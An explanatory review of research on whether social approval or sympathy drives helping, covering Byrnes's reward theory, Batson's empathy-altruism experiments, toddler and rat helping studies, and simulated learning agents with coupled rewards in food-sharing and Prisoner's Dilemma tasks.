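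If a child is born liking smiles, and her parents smile when she shares a toy or hugs her crying brother, the learning rule from the ice example will strengthen sharing and hugging. Smiles that come with eye contact are usually about her, so she doesn't need to work out whom her parents are pleased with.

But she would be learning to produce smiles rather than to please people. Suppose a polite colleague smiles at all ten of your jokes but enjoys only two. If a smile is worth 1, you would learn from a smile detector that each joke is worth 1, and you would keep telling them. If you could detect the colleague's actual amusement, you would learn that a joke is worth 0.2 on average and perhaps tell fewer. A smile detector would also miss a compliment in a letter, and it would register Rita's insult as approval if she smiled as she delivered it.

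Learning could make up for some of this. After hearing many kind words from people who were smiling, your brain might come to expect a smile with kind words and treat that expectation as a reward. The expectation would weaken if you read too many kind letters without seeing a smile, unless the brain stopped correcting it, as it does in Byrnes's theory. If the brain did stop, a learner who started from smiles might come to respond to most kinds of approval without simulating the approving person's feelings. This weakens one of Byrnes's arguments for simulation, that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts.

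Detecting approval by simulation also leads to mistakes, because we tend to assume that other people feel as we would. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old boy who begs an adult to watch him beat the final opponent in a video game. The adult says he doesn't care, but gives in and watches, then repeats that he doesn't care. The boy beams and thanks him. He finds the victory thrilling and assumes that the adult does too, so he enjoys approval that the adult hasn't given. A smile detector wouldn't make this mistake if the adult kept a straight face.

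By either method, you have to be able to recognise other people's feelings, or at least the signs of them, before their approval can reward you. So approval can't be the original source of this ability, but it could improve it considerably. If a girl's family praises her for noticing that her grandmother is tired, she has a reason to look more closely at her grandmother's face next time.

### Who approved first?

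Norms raise a similar problem, because approval can pass on a norm only if somebody already cares about it. One of Byrnes's readers raised this problem about punishment. If the people you admire value honesty, they will like you for being honest. But they will like you for punishing a liar only if they take the punishment as a sign that you value honesty too. They will do that only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. If nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for starting. The reader added that sympathy for victims could explain why people punish harmful acts, but not why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing unfashionable clothes.

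Byrnes replied that punishment could have begun with ordinary quarrels. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to treat her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that if you do something people consider bad, they get angry at you.

Once people know this, they can use anger to show what they value. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, and Ella tells a lie. If Carol gets angry at Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol values honesty too, and Carol enjoys the thought of Doris's approval. Carol may even act angry without feeling much anger.

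The reader found this plausible if Byrnes could explain how people come to see one another as friends or enemies. Byrnes says he hasn't worked that out in detail, and his reply also doesn't explain why Doris valued honesty in the first place.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement* suggests how some of the first norms arose. It draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that our ancestors were hunting together as early as 1.8 million years ago. The hunters divided the meat together, so they could all see who took too much. They also had weapons, which made it harder for the strongest to take what they liked. The hunters might refuse to hunt with someone greedy, or even attack him, so parents had good reason to disapprove of greed in their children. The children could trust this disapproval because their parents had little to gain by misleading them.

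On this account, the first people to disapprove of greed did so because they wanted meat, not approval. The paper offers this as a way norms *could* have begun, and we can't observe whether they began that way. The account explains fair sharing better than it explains kindness to someone who will never be able to hunt.

### Wanting her to be well, or wanting her thanks

Approval Reward can explain why we feel proud when we follow a moral rule and ashamed when we break one, but not why kindness is among the rules. An onlooker who admires you for fetching ice must already value kindness. If every onlooker were like the resentful colleague, you might take pride in laughing at your friend's hurt hand instead.

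Byrnes doesn't expect approval alone to explain kindness, because his account also includes Sympathy Reward. When your friend's relief is rewarding, you come to want her to be well for its own sake. This desire doesn't have to be selfish just because a reward produced it. You want her to be well, just as you want food when you're hungry, rather than a signal in your hypothalamus.

Byrnes describes something close to empathic concern, but it has the same weakness as personal distress. Sympathy Reward depends on how your friend *seems* to be doing, so you can escape the unpleasant feeling without helping her. You could look away, persuade yourself that she is exaggerating, or come to see her as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person. Byrnes thinks that people do all of these things, and that it is harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a friend's suffering.

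Part of his answer is that Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think of yourself as someone who doesn't turn away. Anxiety or love can also hold your attention on her. He thinks Approval Reward also explains why people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they knew about it. Sympathy Reward alone should only remove the distress they felt on learning of it.

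The two rewards sometimes conflict. If there were a perfect antidepressant, Sympathy Reward would give you a reason to slip it into an unhappy friend's drink. She would be furious if she knew, so Approval Reward gives you a reason not to, and Byrnes thinks it usually outweighs Sympathy Reward. Wanting her approval can therefore make you respect her wishes when concern for her happiness alone would not. It can also make you tell her what she wants to hear, such as that her hand looks fine when she ought to have it X-rayed.

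### When both rewards are weak

Byrnes suggests that the best-known kind of psychopathy comes from unusually low physiological arousal. In his theory, arousal multiplies both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If other people cause so little arousal that their importance is 0.1, a boss's pleasure of 3 produces a reward of only 0.3, compared with 6 in the earlier example. Hunger and most other drives don't depend on arousal like this, so someone with psychopathy would want food and comfort as much as anyone else but feel little sympathy, pride or shame.

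This could explain what the psychologist Martha Stout calls the "pity play", in which a person gets what he wants by making others feel sorry for him. Most of us are reluctant to do this, presumably because we don't like to look pathetic. Someone who doesn't care what others think of him would have no such reason to avoid an effective tactic.

The theory fits the suggestion that offenders with psychopathy can share other people's feelings but find little reward in doing so. However, the brain scans behind that suggestion don't show whether low arousal is the reason. The theory also implies that these people should take little pleasure in an enemy's suffering, because arousal multiplies that reward too. Byrnes attributes their pursuit of power to a separate drive to be feared, and thinks they may seek admiration only as a means to something else.

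Low arousal can't account for everyone who lacks concern. One of Byrnes's readers wrote that she had almost no concern for others and felt no guilt, but cared intensely about being liked. Byrnes suggested that she might feel concern without recognising it, since she also had alexithymia, or that she might have learned to shut out other people's suffering because it was so painful to her. She thought the second explanation matched her childhood, when she had been extremely emotional, but said that even then her distress at other people's pain had never made her want to help them.

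## Do people help when nobody can approve?

Byrnes's reader wanted very much to be liked but felt almost no concern for others. If approval is the only source of concern, we should never see the reverse, where someone helps a stranger even though no one will find out. Psychologists have been testing this since the early 1980s.

### Does praise work like money?

In 2008, Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato scanned people's brains while they won money in a simple card game, and again while they learned what strangers supposedly thought of them. Winning money and making a good impression both activated the striatum, part of which responds to reward prediction errors. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* found that anticipating money and anticipating social rewards both activated the dorsal striatum, though receiving the two rewards produced somewhat different activity.

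In 2010, the same three researchers had people in a scanner decide whether to give money to charities or keep it, sometimes with observers watching. People gave more often when they were watched. The ventral striatum was especially active before they gave in public and before they kept the money in private, perhaps because it helps weigh a good reputation against cash. But people also gave in private, so being watched was not the only reason they gave.

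Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million social media posts in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, treating likes as the reward. They adapted a model of how quickly animals press a lever for food. Posting sooner takes more effort, but waiting longer means missing more likes. In a simplified version, waiting *t* hours between posts takes *k*/*t* in effort and loses *rt* in missed likes, where *r* is the average number of likes per hour. The sum of the two is lowest when *t* = √(*k*/*r*). If *k* is 4, the best interval between posts is two hours when you get one like an hour, and one hour when you get four.

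People posted sooner when likes came faster. Researchers controlled the likes in an experiment with 176 people, and the results suggested that the likes caused the change. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) model habits as well as rewards. This matters here because people can keep a habit after the approval that formed it has stopped.

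William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues studied moral behaviour more directly in 2021. They used a program to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. People whose outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage the next day. Doubling the feedback predicted an increase of only about 2 or 3 per cent, but this small effect could add up over many days. In experiments with 240 people, likes for outrage also led to more of it.

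*Morality in the anthropocene* argues that compassion for victims and anger at wrongdoers helped people live in small groups, but that newsfeeds and algorithms can easily exploit these emotions. Brady's results fit this argument, but they are about what people express. You could learn from likes to sound angrier about an injustice without caring any more about the victim.

### How can we tell what a helper wants?

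Someone who gives to charity in public may want to help, to be admired, or both. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) use a story about two colleagues to show how to separate such motives. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly very attentive to Frank, who is rich. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then Suzie's father sends her two tickets. If she invites John instead of Frank, Frank can conclude that she wanted the concert.

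Batson applies the same reasoning to helping in his experiments. The researchers vary how much concern people feel for someone in need, for instance by telling them either to imagine how that person feels or to stay objective. They also let some people get a selfish benefit without helping. If people who feel concern only want the benefit, they should help less when they can get it more easily without helping.

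Batson and his colleagues began with the benefit of escaping one's own distress. In a 1981 experiment, 44 women watched a student called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks, and could offer to take the remaining shocks for her. Some could leave early if they refused, while others would have to keep watching. To vary concern, the researchers described Elaine as either similar to the participant or different from her. The percentages who offered to take the shocks were:

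| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine seemed different** | 18 | 64 |
| **Elaine seemed similar** | 91 | 82 |

Each group had only 11 women, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments with this design. An easy escape reduced helping only among people who felt more distress than concern.

These results count against the idea that concern is just a wish to stop feeling upset. The women could still have been helping to win approval, though, because a woman who left Elaine to her shocks might worry about what the experimenter thought of her.

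### When refusing is secret

In *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation* (1981), Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues proposed that being judged by others is part of why empathy leads to helping, and claimed that people who felt empathy helped more only if others could judge them. In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this claim in two studies.

In two studies, female students learned about a lonely young woman, Janet, and could then volunteer to spend time with her. In the private version, the information about Janet's loneliness and the request for volunteers came from separate sources, so neither Janet nor the experimenter would know if a student refused. All students in the first study got this version. In the second, the researchers varied both privacy and concern. In both studies, students who felt more concern offered more help even when refusing would be secret.

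Students could refuse in secret, which removed the fear of disapproval. But a student who volunteered would meet Janet, who would presumably be grateful, so the hope of being thanked was still a possible motive for helping.

McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the second study with 280 students of both sexes, who could volunteer for up to ten hours. Neither privacy nor the instruction to imagine the lonely person's feelings significantly changed the number of hours they offered. But students who reported more concern offered more hours. When students could refuse privately, each extra point of concern was associated with about 36 per cent more hours.

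The instruction may have been too weak. It raised concern by about a third of a point, which would add only about 12 per cent to the hours at that rate, and a study of this size could easily miss an increase that small. But if changing people's concern doesn't change how much they help, we have only a correlation, which may exist because generally helpful people also report more concern. McCauley and colleagues wrote in a 2022 draft that the results "sit uneasily" with the original evidence, but in the published paper they call them a partially successful replication. The published description seems a little generous for the claim that concern *causes* helping.

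The replication also found that privacy mattered more to some people than to others. Students who strongly believed that people should help those in need volunteered more even in private. Students who said they liked to show others their morality volunteered more only when someone would know. We would expect this if wanting to help and wanting approval are separate motives, and some people have more of one than the other.

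### Can an imagined audience accept excuses?

Approval may still motivate people in private. In Byrnes's account, you can be rewarded by imagining the admiration of people who aren't there, and presumably you can feel ashamed in front of them too. Guilt raises a similar problem for Batson, because students who refuse to help Janet still know they refused.

Batson's team couldn't stop people from judging themselves, so they gave them excuses for not helping. If people help to avoid blame, a good excuse should make them less likely to help, whether the blame would come from a real observer, an imagined one or themselves.

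In one experiment, students saw that either five or two of seven other students had agreed to help a young woman, then decided whether to pledge time themselves. When only two had agreed, students who felt little concern helped less, but those who felt more concern did not. In another experiment, students could work on a task that would spare someone electric shocks or one that could win them a $30 raffle prize. Some learned that most people preferred the kind of task that happened to earn raffle tickets, which gave them a reason other than selfishness for choosing it. Students who felt concern didn't use this excuse either.

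In the third experiment, students could offer to take another person's shocks, but had to pass a test first. When the researchers said most people failed the test, a student could volunteer, do badly on purpose and avoid both the shocks and the blame. Students who felt little concern for the other person did worse when they thought the test was hard, while those who felt more concern did better.

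Batson and Shaw also describe two experiments on rewards. In the first, students expected to help someone avoid electric shocks, but some then lost the chance to help. Those who felt concern were about as pleased when the threat disappeared by chance as when they removed it themselves. If they had wanted credit, they should have been disappointed to lose the chance, even though the other person was safe. In the second, students named the ink colours of words while deciding whether to help a young woman who had lost her parents. People are slower to name the colour of a word related to what they are thinking about. Among students who felt concern, slower responses went with more helping when the words were about her situation, such as "loss" and "adopt", but not when they were words such as "praise" and "guilt".

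Someone who thinks approval explains everything can still reply that the students may have tried harder on the difficult test because they imagined someone who admires people who don't make excuses. That could be true, but like the dissenter's imaginary admirer, it would fit almost any result. The experiment on losing the chance to help is harder to explain this way, because an imagined admirer has little reason to admire you for another person's good luck. Byrnes can explain it, but with Sympathy Reward rather than Approval Reward.

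Sympathy Reward is difficult to rule out by experiment. Kyle Smith and colleagues suggested in 1989 that people help to share the other person's relief, so they should lose interest in helping if they won't hear how things turned out. Batson's team later found evidence against this. But if thoughts can be rewarding, you could enjoy someone's relief just by imagining it.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), make the broader criticism that Batson's team ruled out one selfish motive at a time, each in a different situation. People might have helped Janet to avoid guilt and someone else to avoid disapproval. Excluding disapproval in the first case and guilt in the second would then miss the real motive both times.

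### Helping the part of yourself in someone else

Cialdini and colleagues instead proposed that taking another person's perspective, or being close to them, makes you see more of yourself in them, so helping them is partly helping yourself. They call this feeling *oneness*. If your friend stubs her toe, you might be pained because someone who is partly "you" was hurt, but you wouldn't feel it in your own foot, because oneness doesn't mean confusing your body with hers.

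In their first study, 90 students imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had been evicted. They chose how much they would help, from doing nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their concern for the person and their sense of oneness with them, which was measured partly by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Helping correlated with concern at 0.45 and with oneness at 0.76. Once the researchers took oneness into account, concern explained less than 0.5 per cent of the remaining differences in helping, while oneness explained 30 per cent beyond what the other measures did. They found the same pattern for people who needed help making a phone call and for children who had lost a parent.

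This is a large difference, but the students only said what they would do. The measure of oneness may also have captured how close the relationship was and what people owe each other, rather than any confusion between self and other. One of its two questions asked how readily the students would use "we" for themselves and the other person. You probably say "we" about yourself and your brother and also feel that you ought to take him in if he loses his flat.

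Batson (1997), in *Is Empathy-Induced Helping Due to Self-Other Merging*, replied with two experiments. Participants heard about a young woman in need, a stranger who attended either their own university or a rival one, and either imagined her feelings or tried to stay objective. Participants who felt more concern helped more, whichever university she attended, and none of three measures of merging explained the link. Cialdini's team answered in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that Batson's team had not measured the alternatives properly. They argued that concern alone leads at best to superficial helping, while oneness explains help that requires sacrifice.

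The philosopher Joshua May argues that merging fails as an explanation on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments show. It is hard to see how merging would make helping selfish. If you literally believed you were the evicted student, you would look for a flat for yourself, but if you only see something of yourself in her, you still want *her* to have somewhere to live. Batson's experiment with Kayla and the puppy also counts against merging.

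### What toddlers do before and after praise

An adult's private act of kindness might just be a habit learned from years of approval, but toddlers have had less time to form one. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2006 that 18-month-olds would hand a stranger something he had dropped and was struggling to reach, or open a cupboard when his hands were full. Nearly all the children helped at least once, although the stranger neither rewarded nor thanked them. They rarely picked up things he had thrown down on purpose, so they seem to have understood what he wanted.

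Two years later, Warneken and Tomasello tested whether rewards would make 20-month-olds help more. Some children received a toy each time they helped, some received praise and some received nothing. When the toys stopped, the children who had been getting them helped less than the others. A material reward can apparently replace a wish to help instead of strengthening it. The praised children did not show this drop, so the experiment is not evidence that approval undermines concern. Praise may even have been part of what the children already enjoyed about helping.

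In 2012, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello studied what two-year-olds want by measuring their pupils, which widen when people are alert or upset. The children watched an adult who needed something out of reach. Their pupils shrank when they helped, and about as much when another adult helped, but stayed wider when nobody did. Children who wanted credit should have reacted differently when someone else helped. However, wide pupils could also mean that a child was puzzled by the delay, so the measure doesn't distinguish concern for the adult from a wish to see the action completed.

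In a later study, it did matter who helped. When two- and three-year-olds had accidentally caused the harm, their pupils stayed wide unless they could repair it themselves. This might be an early form of guilt, or the children might have worried about losing the other person's goodwill.

By 18 months, babies have had plenty of time to learn to help. Audun Dahl observed families at home and found that parents encourage, thank and praise babies for helping with chores during their second year. In 2017, Dahl and colleagues tested the effects of encouragement and praise on 69 babies aged 13 to 18 months. Babies under 15 months who received them helped about twice as often as others their age, and continued to help more on several later tasks without them. Older babies helped about as much either way. Encouragement may therefore get babies to start helping, and matter less once they know how.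 It could also have shown the youngest babies what the adult wanted without giving them any new motive.

Batson accepts that much helping by children and non-human primates probably doesn't come from empathic concern. Some of it may have no altruistic motive, and some may have one that comes from another source. A child who hands over a dropped peg may like joining in, without feeling sorry for anyone.

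### Does a rat free its cagemate for company?

Rats probably don't imagine others admiring them, so if they help one another out of concern, that kind of help can't require approval. *Why help others* describes an experiment from the 1960s in which rats pressed a bar to help another rat that was hanging from a harness. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues revived the idea in 2011 by trapping one rat in a plastic tube while another roamed around it. The free rats learned to open the tube. When they could also open a second tube containing chocolate, they typically opened both and left some chocolate for the other rat.

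According to *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, the free rat might have wanted to relieve the other's distress, to have company or to explore the tube. Ben-Ami Bartal's team found that untrained rats opened the tube more often when it held a rat than when it was empty. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained rats to open the door, and these rats also opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than when the tube was empty. So curiosity about the tube is not enough to explain the rescue.

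A desire for company is harder to rule out as a motive. Ben-Ami Bartal's team arranged the door so that opening it released the trapped rat away from the free one, and the free rats kept opening it. But they had already learned to open the door when doing so brought them company, so they might have been acting from habit. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues reversed the order, starting with release into a separate compartment. Their rats showed little interest in freeing another rat this way until they had learned that opening the door could bring them together.

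The rescue also depends on familiarity. In 2014, Ben-Ami Bartal's team raised some rats from birth with rats of a different strain. As adults, these rats freed strangers of the strain they had grown up with, but not strangers of their own strain. That fits learning by association better than an inborn preference for one's own kind. But it doesn't show that the rats were concerned for the trapped strangers, because they might only have wanted the company of a familiar strain.

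The replication in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents* casts doubt on whether the trapped rat is distressed at all. If it isn't, the free rat can hardly be responding to its distress. *Animal empathy reconsidered* uses the chocolate experiment to examine whether such behaviour is full empathy or a selfish desire for contact. The evidence leaves both possible, so the rat experiments don't yet show that concern exists without approval.

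### When there is no victim to feel for

On the simulation account, an obvious reason not to hurt people is that you would feel some of their pain. But people also dislike performing harmful actions when nobody will be hurt. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked people to do things such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. The participants knew that everything was pretend, but their small blood vessels still narrowed, which is a sign of stress.

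*Simulating murder* reports that people's blood vessels narrowed more when they pretended to harm someone than when they watched someone else pretend to, or when they performed harmless actions that took as much effort. Physical exertion doesn't explain the difference, and neither does imagining the victim's pain, unless people imagine it more vividly when they act themselves. In another part of the study, people whose vessels narrowed more in response to stress were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

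Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, distinguish an aversion to an action's outcome from an aversion to the action itself, and argue that both influence what we condemn. If you would hate to stab someone, you may condemn another person's stabbing partly for that reason, and not only because you feel for the victim.

Cushman explains the second kind of aversion by *model-free* learning, which stores a value for an action without storing the reason for it. If a child is punished for each blow, the learning rule from the ice example lowers the value of hitting, so the child can come to dislike hitting without thinking about anyone's pain. *Model-based* learning predicts what an action will lead to, so it would not produce an aversion to a fake gun. Ayars (2016) describes Cushman applying this distinction to the dilemma of whether to push a man off a bridge to save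 five people. We value the five lives, but we find pushing someone repellent in itself.

Ayars objects that we learn to dislike many actions without thinking them immoral, so moral judgement must involve something more. There is also little evidence that people who have received different punishments come to different moral judgements. Since few participants had shot anyone, their aversion must have spread from other actions, or from what they had seen and heard about guns.

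Even if Cushman is right about how we learn the aversion, the punishment could have been a parent's anger or the sight of another child crying. The child would have learned not to hit from disapproval in the first case and from sympathy in the second. The adult's reaction to the fake gun might be the same either way.

### One source among several

The claim that approval is the only source of concern fits the evidence badly. Its defenders would have to say that people who help in private are trying to please an imagined observer who would accept no excuse for not helping, and that two-year-olds want credit for helping but don't mind if someone else gets it. They could perhaps say both, but then almost no evidence could count against their theory.

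Approval is much more plausible as one source of moral behaviour. It makes people give more and express more outrage, and it seems to help the youngest babies start helping. But in each case the researchers measured what people did, and someone can learn to behave kindly without coming to care.

Approval might also maintain concern that began for another reason. If your friends admire you for visiting someone in hospital, you will probably keep visiting, and you may become fonder of the patient as you get to know her. Nobody has tested this properly, because hiding one decision from other people in an experiment doesn't remove the effects of a lifetime of approval. We would need to follow people who care for someone for years without thanks, such as a relative with severe dementia, and see whether their concern fades faster when nobody else notices their care.

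## What makes learning agents help one another?

Artificial agents, unlike the people who take part in experiments, have no history of praise and blame. An agent here is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward, and its builders decide what it can perceive and what counts as a reward. They can let an agent know exactly how hungry another one is without that hunger affecting its own reward, which is impossible with people. They can also make its reward depend on the other agent's hunger without letting it perceive that hunger.

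### Half of a partner's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) modelled their agents on *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within safe limits. Each agent has an energy level and a *drive*, a number that grows as its energy moves away from the ideal. The reward at each step is proportional to how much the drive has fallen, so an agent is rewarded for eating when hungry and penalised for becoming hungrier.

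Their simplest task resembles an experiment by Frans de Waal in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them had any. At each step, one agent, the possessor, either eats or passes food to its partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless it gets food, and an agent with low energy stays low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

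An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor eats, its own energy is sure to stay high. If it passes the food, there is a 10 per cent chance that its drive will rise by about 2.94, an average increase of 0.29, with no benefit to itself. A possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy should therefore always eat. But if half of the partner's drive counts towards the possessor's, passing the food also lowers the possessor's drive by about 1.47, which outweighs the average increase of 0.29. Yoshida and Man call this link between the agents' drives *homeostatic coupling*.

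Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. One could perceive the partner's energy but had no coupling, one had only the coupling, one had both, and one had neither. They call the perception cognitive empathy and the coupling affective empathy. But coupling alone is more like emotional contagion, because the possessor can't tell whose hunger is lowering its reward.

In 20 training runs of each version, only the two versions with the coupling learned to keep both agents going for long. Without the coupling, a possessor that perceived its partner's energy did no better than one that knew nothing about it. Perception did improve the help that the coupling produced, because the possessor became more likely to pass food when the partner's energy was low, instead of passing it often whether or not the partner needed any.

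### Reading a partner's expression from one's own

In a harder task, the partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other, so the possessor has to fetch the food and carry it across. In one version, the possessor also has to work out the partner's energy from its outward expression, a list of five numbers calculated from the energy level by a fixed formula that both agents share. The possessor knows its own energy and expression, so it can use them to train a *decoder* to calculate energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression.

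The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average, with a trained decoder and with one left in its random starting state. Where there are two figures, one is for a possessor that perceived the partner's expression itself, and the other is for a possessor that perceived the decoder's estimate.

| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception only** | 356 or 342 | 368 or 295 |
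| **Coupling only** | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| **Both** | 2,625 or 2,812 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

An agent that starts at its ideal energy level would last about 333 steps without eating, so possessors with perception only probably gave their partners almost nothing.

The decoder applies a rule that the possessor learned from its own case, much as a baby who hears herself cry while hungry could learn that crying goes with hunger. This isn't simulation in the usual sense, because the possessor doesn't become hungry, even off-line, to find out what an expression means. The next step is closer to simulation, because the possessor puts its estimate of the partner's energy into the formula for its own drive, and so treats the partner's hunger as bad in the way its own hunger is bad.

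The results suggest that referring to one's own case matters more for coupling than for perception. Possessors with both perception and coupling did about equally well whether they perceived the expression itself or the decoder's estimate, so they could learn when to help without referring to their own case. But when they perceived the expression itself and only the coupling relied on the decoder, leaving the decoder untrained cut survival from 2,625 steps to 1,125. Byrnes proposes roughly this division, in which we can understand other people by any method but need something trained on our own feelings to be moved by them.

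However, the model doesn't show that being moved requires this. In the simpler task, the program gave the possessor the partner's true energy directly, and the coupling still worked. An accurate forecast from any source would presumably work too. Even an untrained decoder kept partners alive more than three times as long as perception alone, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect and can't fully explain. Perhaps the untrained decoder's output still varies with the partner's energy, so that reducing this output sometimes happens to keep the partner fed.

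The decoder also depends on the two agents being alike. If a starving partner looked the way the possessor looks when full, the possessor would let it starve and have no sign of a mistake. Amornbunchornvej (2026) argues in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* that such misunderstandings are unavoidable when agents share outward labels but represent what lies behind them differently, and that the mistaken agent can't detect the error until the agents' actions diverge.

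### Did the design guarantee the result?

In Yoshida and Man's study, the possessor with perception only had no reason to help, because its reward depended on its own energy and the partner could do nothing for it. The episode ended for both of them if the partner starved, but the rewards for losing and regaining energy roughly cancel out over time, so a longer life was worth little in itself. The results therefore leave open whether knowing about another's need can be enough to make an agent help.

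Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, makes the same point with a smaller agent that doesn't learn. Sanyal wrote its decision process by hand, so anyone can inspect each step. The agent predicts how each plan would affect its own internal state and chooses the plan with the best result for itself. In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent eats the food unless the partner's distress counts at least 0.91 times as much as its own. When the partner's distress counts 0.95 times as much, the agent passes the food and ends with 0.54 instead of 0.79, while the partner ends with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

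The agent stopped helping when Sanyal removed the coupling and left the rest of the agent intact. It also stopped when Sanyal replaced the partner's energy with an incorrect value. As Sanyal acknowledges, nothing about the partner can affect the agent's choice without the coupling, so the experiment doesn't rule out that observation could lead to helping in a richer system. The coupling also wasn't always enough to produce helping. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch the food, a coupling weight of 0.25 led to a rescue when living and moving used little energy, but no weight up to 1 led to one when they used more.

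The coupling plays much the same role as Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. Unlike the spillover in the two-feature example, it doesn't fade with experience, because it is part of the reward. But it may not amount to concern. Some of Batson's participants could leave while watching Elaine receive shocks, which helped distinguish concern from personal distress. Yoshida and Man's agents could escape the effect of a partner's hunger only by feeding the partner. If they could also press a button to hide the partner's expression, they might learn to do that instead.

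### How much should the other's payoff count?

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separate knowing from caring in a different way. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

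The model uses *active inference*, a theory on which agents choose the actions with the lowest *expected free energy*. This quantity combines how undesirable the expected outcome is with how much the agent expects to learn. Leaving out the part about learning, the agent chooses between actions by this score:

score = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

The weight λ is 0 for an agent that ignores its partner's payoff and 1 for an agent that ignores its own. Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand, and the agent can't change it.

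The agent predicts its partner's next move in two ways. It calculates which move would serve the partner best, given how often the agent has cooperated. It also keeps a large set of guesses about the partner's character, including how readily the partner returns cooperation and how much weight it gives to the agent's payoff. After each move, the agent uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the guesses that made that move likely. It relies more on these guesses as their predictions come to agree.

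Simulation theory inspired Albarracin and colleagues, and their agent's model of its partner has the same structure as its model of itself. But the predictions come from separate components, and the agent doesn't run its own full decision process for the partner. The method is closer to inverse planning than to simulation as Goldman describes it.

When both agents had a λ of 0, they almost never cooperated with each other, whether or not they could learn about each other's character. When both had a λ of 0.6, they both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Learning about the partner helped a little at values between these, raising mutual cooperation from 47 to 53 per cent with a cooperative partner and a λ of 0.4.

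An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner that ignored its payoff and defected, and it earned about 5 points less per round. In a similar test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway. It did so because, when the partner is certain to defect, the formula gives cooperating a score of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defecting a score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.

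The formula even makes an agent cooperate more readily with a defector than with a cooperator. When the agent cooperates with a defector, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 4, so cooperating is worthwhile if λ is above 0.2. When it cooperates with a cooperator, it loses 2 points and its partner gains 3, so λ has to be above 0.4. People usually become less generous when someone exploits them, and Byrnes's switch between friend and enemy could explain this. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on what the agent learns about its partner, but they haven't yet tested this.

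Their evidence that prediction alone doesn't lead to cooperation comes from agents that consider only the current round. Suppose an agent with λ = 0 looks two rounds ahead and correctly predicts that its partner plays *tit-for-tat*, copying the agent's last move. If the partner is about to cooperate, defecting twice would earn 5 + 1 = 6 points, but cooperating now and defecting next time would earn 3 + 5 = 8. The agent makes a new plan every round, so it would keep putting off the defection.

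Albarracin and colleagues found something similar with a λ of 0.3. Their agent cooperated with tit-for-tat 47 per cent of the time when it looked one round ahead, and 95 per cent when it looked two rounds ahead. So an agent can be reliably helpful because it predicts that helping will benefit it. We also can't infer much about an agent's motives from its defection, since agents that valued their partner's losses behaved almost exactly like agents that ignored their partner.

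### Using one's own policy to recognise another agent

*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) uses one agent's *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) as a starting point for working out another's. This is closer to simulation than either of the previous models.

An agent first learned to collect food on a grid. A system that started with this agent's networks then watched a second agent, which had learned to head for an edge of the grid, and a decoy that moved at random. To work out what the second agent would probably do, the system predicted what would follow each possible action and how good that would be for that agent. When its prediction was wrong, it adjusted its networks, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. This resembles Gordon's suggestion that we treat other people as ourselves by default and record only the differences.

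The system then had to play the second agent's game itself. After 35 episodes, it did far better than a random walk and almost as well as the agent it had watched. It had apparently worked out that agent's goal without being misled by the decoy. But Kuhn and colleagues report no comparison with a system that started from random networks, so we can't tell how much the first agent's policy helped. The two agents also had the same design, and nobody has tested how well the method works on agents that are less alike.

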